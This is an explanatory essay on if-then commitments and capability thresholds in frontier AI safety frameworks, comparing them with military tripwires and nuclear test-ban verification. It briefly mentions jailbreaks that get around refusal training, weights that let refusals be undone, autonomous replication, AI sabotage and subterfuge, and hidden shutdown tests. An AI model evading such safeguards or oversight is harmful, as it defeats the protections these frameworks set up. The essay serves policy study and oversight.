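# Tripwires, thresholds and if-then commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks

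## What an if-then commitment is

An if-then commitment is a conditional promise about AI safety. If a model proves to have a particular dangerous capability, then particular protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model's release or further development until they are. The companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing such promises in 2023, in policies they wrote for themselves. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to those policies.

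Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In the example, a model can do the work of an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons for anyone who asks. Under Karnofsky's commitment, the developer could offer that model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model's weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not release the model, or even store it.

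### The parts in working order

The example has six parts: a threat, a trigger, a test, someone who decides, a response, and a rule for the case where the response is not ready.

The threat comes first because it explains why the capability matters. Someone with the right experience could make some chemical and biological weapons on a modest budget and without especially rare materials. Few people have that experience, and very few of them would want to use it this way. Karnofsky suggests that an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video, and that a model as good as the expert would give every user such a coach. He adds that the danger depends on more than AI, since tight control of DNA synthesis, for instance, might stop even a well-advised novice.

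Many threats do not need an if-then commitment. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats that had a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion, and whose protections are hard to build. Where a quick, cheap fix exists, the developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible. Large-scale fraud might also fall outside the list, because banks would spend more on detection after the first incidents, which might limit the losses.

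The trigger is the "if" of the commitment. Karnofsky calls a capability that serves as a trigger a "tripwire capability." In his weapons example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the Carnegie primer's notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. Karnofsky offers these figures as illustrations and leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

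The test for the capability has to be indirect, because the decisive experiment would mean asking novices to make and release a weapon. Evaluators can give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. More often, when Karnofsky wrote, they asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. Those questions are much easier than the real task, so a poor score gives some reassurance, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has the dangerous capability. To allow for this uncertainty, a developer can set a safety buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is plainly there.

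Under a voluntary policy, the developer reviews the results and decides whether the condition has been met, and it also bears the burden of saying yes. Karnofsky found two early company policies that provided for telling the board or the wider staff about key decisions and stated an intention to commission outside audits. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that five leading companies had published fuller policies, but that these still sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

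The response in the weapons example combines two safeguards, making the model reliably refuse dangerous requests and keeping its weights secure, and each is weak without the other. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even a model that no one could jailbreak would be unsafe if its weights leaked, because anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training. Other commitments call for different responses, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists options ranging from restricting access to pausing release or development.

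The remaining part, a rule for what happens if the response is not ready, is the main thing that distinguishes a commitment from a plan. Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer may not have a model with the tripwire capability until the safeguards exist, and he concedes that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Google DeepMind's original policy was looser, in that the company would either put deployment or development on hold or add further measures, such as more precise early-warning tests.

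### From a proposal to company policy and law

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, published the general proposal on 26 September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) METR asked each developer to settle five matters ahead of time:

- which observations would show that it is, or might be, unsafe to go on building more capable models
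- which protections would contain the risk
- how the developer will catch early warning signs
- whether it is prepared to pause if the protections cannot be improved quickly
- how outsiders can check that all this happens.

Besides bioweapons, METR gave the example of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. It said that a policy might require an indefinite pause for more extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research. A month later, METR revised its introduction because some readers feared it was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation. In the revised text, METR says that the policies are not a substitute and that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

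METR had been consulting on the idea before it published, but Anthropic published first, releasing its Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in the first half of 2024. The British government took up the approach for the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, it described setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to mitigations at each one, and being ready to pause if those mitigations are not in place.

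At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close their models came, and to explain how they had chosen the thresholds. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep risk below the threshold. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own.

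Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By late 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other twelve had, and the most recent count, in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), is also twelve.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. If-then commitments are promises within a framework, but a company can publish a framework without making any. METR compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

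Companies write these policies themselves, and they also revise them. Zhu collected 43 versions, including some that companies had replaced without changing the version label, and traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions omitted 30 percent of the important changes and mentioned about another third without making clear what had changed or in which direction. An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

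The law now limits that freedom somewhat. As METR notes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

### What a threshold can measure

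The Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimated risk, or by other factors such as the safeguards in place. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold, which differ in how easy they are to measure and how closely they track the feared harm.

A compute threshold is a limit set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses one, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer can measure compute easily and forecast it before training begins, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

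A risk threshold, at the other end, limits the probability and severity of harm itself. Older industries already use them. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. Limiting risk directly is right in principle, but Koessler and colleagues judge that estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable to base decisions on, and that a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce low estimates.

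A capability threshold lies between the two and marks the ability at which existing safeguards are no longer enough. Abilities track danger better than compute does, and evaluators can test for them more easily than they can estimate risk. The paper recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, map the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, and set the trigger at the ability where the estimated risk would pass the limit. Companies would then decide mainly by capability, and the risk threshold would justify where the trigger is set. The capability is therefore a measurable proxy for the harm, and a company can set the threshold at the wrong level even when its tests work perfectly.

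### The case for a conditional promise

The strongest attraction of if-then commitments is political, because they can win support from people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years and people who expect it in decades, or never, disagree about what to do today, but they may agree about what to do if a certain capability appears. METR pitched its proposal to both groups, including those who wanted a moratorium. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early essay in support, argued that RSPs offered campaigners for a pause the kind of concrete proposal they lacked. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) applied the same reasoning to government. It called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, so that requirements tighten if progress is fast and relax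 if it slows. It also called on companies to make "if-then" commitments immediately, to cover the time until regulation is complete.

If-then commitments also help developers prepare. Strong security for model weights can take years to build, and a developer that starts when the danger appears will finish too late. A written trigger gives the company a rough date to plan towards. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic said several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. Regulators can also learn from the commitments, since companies can try out tests and safeguards before anyone writes them into law.

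Advocates are nearly right to add that the heavy costs fall only on dangerous models. A model that lacks the dangerous capability escapes the restrictions, but its developer still pays for the tests, and Anthropic's hiring shows that preparation costs money well before any trigger is met. A sceptic who signs accepts a modest expense now to avoid a general slowdown.

Better drafting will not remove some objections. One is that a careful company may stop while a careless one carries on. METR answered with an escape clause. A developer that has exhausted other ways of preventing the risk from its rivals may in some scenarios continue, if it openly tells its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe. This lets the careful company keep competing, but the promise then gives way under competition. Karnofsky also accepts that the method suits a few large catastrophes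 better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that today's list of triggers may leave out the most important danger. He replies, in part, that some protections, especially the security of model weights, would help against threats nobody has yet listed.

People who are worried about AI and people who are not can sign the same if-then commitment because each side expects future tests to prove it right. This works only if they can later agree on what the tests found. METR made its claim of broad appeal conditional on evaluations being "sufficiently accurate", and it worried both about tests that miss the danger and about tests that constantly raise false alarms. Bengio and colleagues warned that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. The Seoul signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds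 have been breached", and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) called for outsiders to be able to verify this. All of this requires the "if" to describe something people can observe.

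## Tripwires and thresholds in deterrence and arms control

Governments needed observable triggers long before AI companies did, and much of the vocabulary of frontier safety frameworks resembles theirs. A tripwire is literally a cord stretched across a path that sets off an alarm or a mine when an intruder walks into it. Military strategists use the word for a small force stationed where an invader would have to attack it. The force is too weak to stop the invasion, but attacking it means fighting the much stronger country that sent it.

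### Soldiers as a tripwire

West Berlin was the classic case. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and the American, British and French troops there could not have held it against the Soviet army. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to found deterrence theory, wrote "Bluntly, they can die" when he considered what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do there.

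Soviet troops could not seize the city by force without fighting the garrison there. Nobody could hide such a fight or mistake it for something else, and Moscow and Washington would both know of it within hours. An American president who might hesitate to risk nuclear war over a German city would find it much harder to do nothing about thousands of dead or captured Americans. Soviet leaders could foresee this, which gave them a reason not to attack. American troops in South Korea played the same part for decades, stationed on the likely invasion route between the northern border and Seoul.

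Schelling argues that a government can make a threat believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. A bare promise to fight for a distant city is doubtful, because the government may be better off breaking it once the attack comes. Stationing troops there as a tripwire makes the promise harder to break. A president could still refuse to respond, so a wider war becomes likely but not automatic.

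The arrangement depends on four conditions, which apply equally to any other line that is meant to bring a response:

- It is visible. Both sides can tell whether someone has crossed it.
- It is known in advance. The other side knows where the line is and roughly what will follow.
- It is hard to evade. The other side cannot get what it wants by going round the line or stopping just short of it.
- It is answered. Whoever drew the line would find it difficult to withhold the response.

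### How states get round a line

Some lines meet these conditions more easily than others. Schelling argued that limits in war hold best when they are simple and obvious, and when they mark a difference in kind. In his example, two enemies who cannot talk to each other can still settle on using no poison gas, but to allow a little they would have to agree how much, where and against whom. Rivers, borders and the first use of a nuclear weapon can serve as limits for the same reason. A point on a continuous scale lacks this advantage, because a point slightly further along would do just as well.

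An opponent can erode a threshold by moving in small steps. Schelling compared this to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. No single step seems worth punishing, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) presents a theory of international crises in which one state draws red lines and the other looks for something it can take without crossing them. The second state takes it quickly, by fait accompli, leaving the first to accept the loss or start a war. Altman identifies four weaknesses in red lines that invite this: a line can be arbitrary, with nothing to set it apart from the points on either side; imprecise, so that the two sides can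 dispute what counts as crossing it; unverifiable, so that nobody can prove a crossing; or incomplete, leaving open another route to the same gain.

A nuclear threshold can be ambiguous, hard to verify or incomplete. Israel had pledged not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 American officials asked what the word meant. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. A ban on assembling a bomb is hard to verify because the work can be done in an ordinary building, whereas a nuclear test produces seismic waves that can be detected. A ban on extracting plutonium is incomplete if it leaves a country free to enrich uranium.

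The tripwire in Berlin did not cover a blockade. In June 1948, Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors without firing on anyone, which threatened to leave the city without food and coal. The Western powers also avoided force, responding with an airlift that Soviet forces could have stopped only by shooting first.

In Altman's data on territorial crises, two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. The data cover only seizures that happened, so on their own they cannot show what share of clear lines held. A clear line also will not restrain an opponent who is willing to accept the consequences of crossing it. A review in South Asian Voices points out that Altman's account assumes states are reluctant to use force first, but India and Pakistan have often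 done so when they saw an opportunity.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Treaties can avoid vague wording by stating a limit as a number, but someone still has to measure it. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons (the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT) from the end of March 1976. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit ruled out full-scale tests of the largest warheads, but no physical change occurs at 150 kilotons, and the negotiators could have chosen 140 or 160.

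*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, divides the monitoring into three steps: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield, or the energy it released. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, but estimating the yield was "remarkably contentious."

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the size of the waves that reach distant stations, using a relationship worked out from explosions of known yield. That relationship came from American and French tests and was calibrated for Nevada, where hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock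 that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there produced much larger waves at distant stations than an equal one in Nevada, so analysts who used the Nevada relationship without a correction greatly overestimated Soviet yields.

Even with the right correction, individual yield estimates vary. The State Department gave the uncertainty as a factor of two at 95 percent confidence. Lamb (1988) calculated in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that a legal test of exactly 150 kilotons would therefore produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons, or half to twice the true yield, 95 times out of 100. A 300-kiloton test, twice the limit, had one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less.

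Better methods would have narrowed the range. The table's last column gives the chance that a 200-kiloton test, a clear violation, would produce an estimate within the limit. The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that analysts have corrected properly for the geology.

| Error factor | Method | Range of estimates for a 150-kiloton test | Chance that a 200-kiloton test appears legal |
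|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Seismic methods in official use in the 1980s | 75 to 300 kilotons | about 21 percent |
| 1.5 | Several newer seismic methods combined | 100 to 225 kilotons | about 8 percent |
| 1.3 | Seismic methods at a calibrated site, or a cable buried beside the explosion | 115 to 195 kilotons | about 2 percent |

These errors had political consequences. In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence weak. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it. If a country tests exactly at the limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. Statistical studies of all the Soviet tests found them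 consistent with compliance.

*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blames the accusations on a failure to account properly for the difference between the two sites. The US government had accepted in 1977 that the size of the waves depends on the location, but the corrections it then applied were too small. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports sceptics' argument that the uncertainty, an error factor of two, made the treaty basically unverifiable.

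That argument is weaker than it seems, because a government planning to cheat cannot know beforehand whether a particular test will produce a high estimate or a low one, and every further test adds to the risk. By Lamb's calculation, the chance that two 300-kiloton tests would both appear legal is one in 1,600. Random error can therefore hide an occasional violation but is unlikely to hide a series of them. The systematic error from the geology did more harm, because it affected every Soviet test in the same direction and made a country that was probably complying appear to be cheating.

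According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two sides agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate then withheld its consent, partly because it doubted that the treaty could be verified, so the two sides did not exchange the data that might have eased those doubts.

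The solution was to measure closer to the explosion. In CORRTEX, the method the Reagan administration favoured, technicians lower a cable into a second hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and analysts use the rate at which the cable shortens to work out the wave's speed and then the yield. This requires foreign technicians at the test site. A new protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed such measurements for the larger tests, along with other on-site inspection and seismic monitoring. The treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* credits the negotiations with producing methods that later proved important for the comprehensive ban on testing, and the U.S. Department of State (2025) still covers the treaty in its compliance report.

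The 150-kiloton threshold was still useful despite measurement error, for reasons that are relevant to AI. The two sides could quantify the error, improve the instruments and decide in advance how to treat a marginal reading. A test at 160 kilotons also gave little advantage over one at 150. The Office of Technology Assessment advised considering this when choosing any future limit, which might be set higher to avoid leaving room for especially significant tests just above it.

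A complete ban on testing would have been a more natural line in Schelling's sense than the arbitrary 150-kiloton limit, since "none" needs no further definition, but it would have been harder to monitor. No country could hide a 150-kiloton explosion. Below one or two kilotons, however, a country could muffle an explosion in an underground cavity, and seismologists could not confidently distinguish it from the many small earthquakes and industrial blasts of similar size.

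### How much uranium counts as a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Inspectors use these figures to set their goals, such as detecting within about a month that one significant quantity of unused plutonium has gone missing.

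Both numbers are conventions rather than physical boundaries. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacture. The amount needed may be above or below that figure, depending on the designer's skill. "Highly enriched" is also a convention. It means at least 20 percent uranium-235, although weapon designers generally prefer around 90 percent. The figures are useful because inspectors can weigh material and governments have agreed on what weight should cause concern.

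Problems arise when people treat the convention as the danger itself. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's red line for Iran, which was having a nuclear weapon, with Prime Minister Netanyahu's, which was having the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's position implicitly treated a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb.

Drawing the line at nuclear material had a practical advantage. *A Redline for Iran?* (Foreign Affairs, 2021) estimated that Iran would probably still need a year or two to turn its material into a weapon that a missile could carry, but that this later work would be much harder to detect and stop because inspectors did not track it. Crossing a line at the uranium is therefore easier to detect than crossing one at the weapon, but it happens much further from the feared harm. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*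 (2016), Lebovic objects that the early efforts on Iran focused too much on finding a red line at all, and that a preference for tangible indicators draws attention away from a government's goals.

### Where the AI terms come from

The one documented case of an AI company borrowing its vocabulary from another field involves laboratory safety, not deterrence or arms control. Anthropic (2023) wrote that its AI Safety Levels were "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels, which prescribe stricter precautions for handling more dangerous organisms. It acknowledged that the comparison fails in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were meant for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the next level and promised to define each later one before reaching it.

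According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company dropped that promise in March 2025 because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." A biosafety officer can assign a known virus to a level and leave it there, but a model may be highly capable in biology and less so in automating research, and each ability may call for different safeguards.

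"Tripwire" has at least three possible sources. Karnofsky proposed a list of tripwire capabilities without deriving the word from military strategy. Nick Bostrom had used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for diagnostic tests, possibly hidden from the AI system, that shut the system down if they detect danger. These tests could cover the system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its internal processes. In 1992, Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released a security program named Tripwire, which records a fingerprint of each important file on a computer and reports any change. In both of these uses, people place the tripwire inside a system they control, which is closer to Karnofsky's meaning than the Berlin garrison is, but this similarity is not evidence that his use came from either one.

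The origin of the word "critical" in Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels is no easier to trace. The company defines the levels by the severe harm that a model could help cause without safeguards, but this doesn't explain why it chose the word. The definition doesn't imply a tipping point like that of a nuclear reactor, which the word may bring to mind. A reactor goes critical when its chain reaction just sustains itself.

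| AI term | Older use it recalls | Link |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Level | US biosafety levels | Documented by Anthropic |
| Tripwire capability | Tripwire forces, Bostrom's shutdown tests, security software | Resemblance |
| Capability threshold | Treaty limits such as 150 kilotons | Resemblance |
| Critical Capability Level | Criticality in a reactor | Resemblance |
| High and Critical capability | Severity ratings for software flaws | Resemblance |
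| Red line | Diplomatic warnings, in this sense since the 1970s | Same meaning, no documented route into company policies |

### A threshold that binds the company itself

The most important difference from deterrence is that a company's capability threshold is a rule for the company itself, which sets the threshold, monitors it and has to respond if a model reaches it. The Berlin garrison was a warning to the Soviet Union, but a frontier safety framework has no adversary to warn. Some writers have proposed red lines over AI between states, which would again involve an adversary.

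The weaknesses Altman identifies therefore work differently in a company policy. An adversary can exploit vague wording in a threshold set between states, but in a frontier safety framework the company itself can exploit it by reading the threshold narrowly when a release is due. Verification also differs. Outside seismologists could use their own instruments to check US government claims about the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, but there may be no such check on a company's test results unless the company lets outsiders in or the law requires it.

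Self-assessment also has advantages. A developer can examine its own model far more closely than a seismic station in another country could examine a Soviet test, and it can choose to treat doubtful results cautiously. Under the test ban, a reading slightly over the limit did not by itself count as a violation. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, by contrast, the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

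Self-binding is a better comparison than deterrence. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he asks for release. The plan works because other people control the rope. A company usually keeps more control over its own policy than Ulysses had over the rope. Under the same 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting an outside trust. Anthropic had to publish the changes before they took effect. The policy also had an escape clause like METR's, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world.

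Engineering offers a stricter model. American rules for nuclear power plants set safety limits on measured quantities such as temperature and pressure. Automatic protective devices must act before the plant reaches a limit, and if the plant does exceed one, the operator must shut the reactor down. This is much like an if-then commitment with a safety buffer, and like frontier safety frameworks, the rules govern the operator's own conduct. But a reactor operator needs the regulator's approval to change the limits, and the limits are set in physical units, which capability thresholds rarely have. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons, for instance, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them, so someone at the company had to decide how much help was significant.

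## How companies word their capability thresholds

Anthropic kept the words "significantly help" when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. An AI system reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to make or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them.

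OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only the difference the model makes compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses both levels.

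The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its Critical Capability Level for these weapons by expected harm. A model reaches the level if, in reference scenarios, the help it gives people with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm at a severe scale.

In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta defined its thresholds by working backwards from harm. It listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and then the scenarios that could lead to each one. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk.

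| Policy | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | Not stated | Make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Implied by "additional" | Carry out a reference scenario |
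| Meta, February 2025 | People of low or moderate skill | Enough to carry out a whole scenario | Other available means, implied by "uniquely" | Bring about a listed outcome |

### Who is helped, and how much

These differences can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. If a model can coach a biology graduate through making a toxin but can't help disperse it, it has reached OpenAI's threshold, which covers only creating the threat, but arguably not Anthropic's, which also covers using the weapon. If a model can help biology graduates produce a usable weapon but can't do the same for physics graduates, it still reaches OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI's novice has a *relevant* technical background. Anthropic's example of a background is any science or engineering degree, so it is debatable whether helping only the biologists is enough.

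None of the four companies attaches a number to the amount of help, though they could have. Karnofsky's illustration in the Carnegie primer included a budget, a deadline and a 10 percent chance of success. OpenAI comes closest to explaining its adjective in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which restates the thresholds as numbered tiers with examples. OpenAI (2026) introduced that document on 28 May to show how its practices meet Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A Tier 1 model may give step-by-step procedures with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures. A Tier 2 model, the equivalent of High, gives help similar to talking with a subject expert and "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting." The examples clarify what OpenAI means, but an evaluator would still have to choose a tier for a model that troubleshoots well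 on some days and badly on others.

Anthropic has a separate, more exact threshold for novel weapons that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. It concerns help to a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if such a team could use it to design and deploy the weapon from start to finish, where the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote suggests that "small" might mean hundreds. Anthropic again gives no figure for how much the model must help. But whether a model could replace a specialist is easier to argue about than whether it helps "significantly", because evaluators can ask practising weapons scientists whom such a team would need.

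The companies also differ in what they judge. A model can do less alone than when it is connected to a web browser, laboratory software and a program that lets it work through long tasks. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to produce a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's evaluators also test models with the best such tools available at the time. They treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone may later find better tools.

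Anthropic bases its threshold for sabotage by AI systems on usage as well as capability, under the heading "capability or usage threshold". The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access and more work. Capability tests alone would not detect this, so someone also has to track how the company uses its models.

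### Compared with what?

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do, so its size depends on what the model is compared with. In an invented example, groups of 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for making a weapon. Five succeed with the tools of 2021, 15 with the best AI models of 2023, 36 with a free model that anyone can download today, and 40 with a company's new model. If the company counts help as "significant" when it at least doubles the number of successes, the new model's help is significant compared with the 2021 tools or the 2023 models, but not compared with the free model.

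| Comparison | Successes without the new model | Successes with it | Increase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5 | 40 | 8 times | Threshold reached |
| Best models of 2023 | 15 | 40 | 2.7 times | Threshold reached |
| Today's free model | 36 | 40 | 1.1 times | Threshold not reached |

The model and the novices' results with it are the same in every row. Only the comparison changes the verdict.

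There is a serious argument for comparing a new model with whatever is available today. If anyone can already download a model that is nearly as good, withholding the new one prevents little harm and loses the company customers. But this kind of comparison allows danger to build up in small steps. Suppose five models appear in turn, each raising the success rate by 30 percent over the one before. None of them doubles the rate, but together they raise it from 5 in 100 to almost 19 in 100.

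A fixed date prevents that, but the choice of date matters. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT, so all the help that chatbots have given counts towards its threshold. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares a world that has the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Help that those models could already give therefore counts for OpenAI but not for Anthropic. Fixed baselines also become harder to recreate. An evaluator can forbid a control group to use chatbots, but ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a group with "internet access only" sees AI output that it would not have seen in 2021. The same problem affects Tier 1 of OpenAI's governance document, which compares the model with search engines and public information, while Tier 2 in the same table uses 2021 tools as its baseline.

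Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, another company's release may change the safeguards that OpenAI requires, but not whether a model has High capability. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. This arrangement is better because it lets a company respond to competition without having to describe a dangerous model as safe.

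Meta's use of the word "uniquely" has the opposite effect. Read strictly, it means a model no longer counts as critical once a rival releases one that is just as dangerous.

### Which dangers get a threshold

A company has to choose its dangers before it can word a threshold for any of them. Karnofsky's 2024 sketch arrived at six candidate tripwire capabilities:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
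- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research and development, or dramatically speeding it up.

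Karnofsky had no product to release, but he still needed the word "dramatically" for most of the items on the list. The word partly reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins on each scale.

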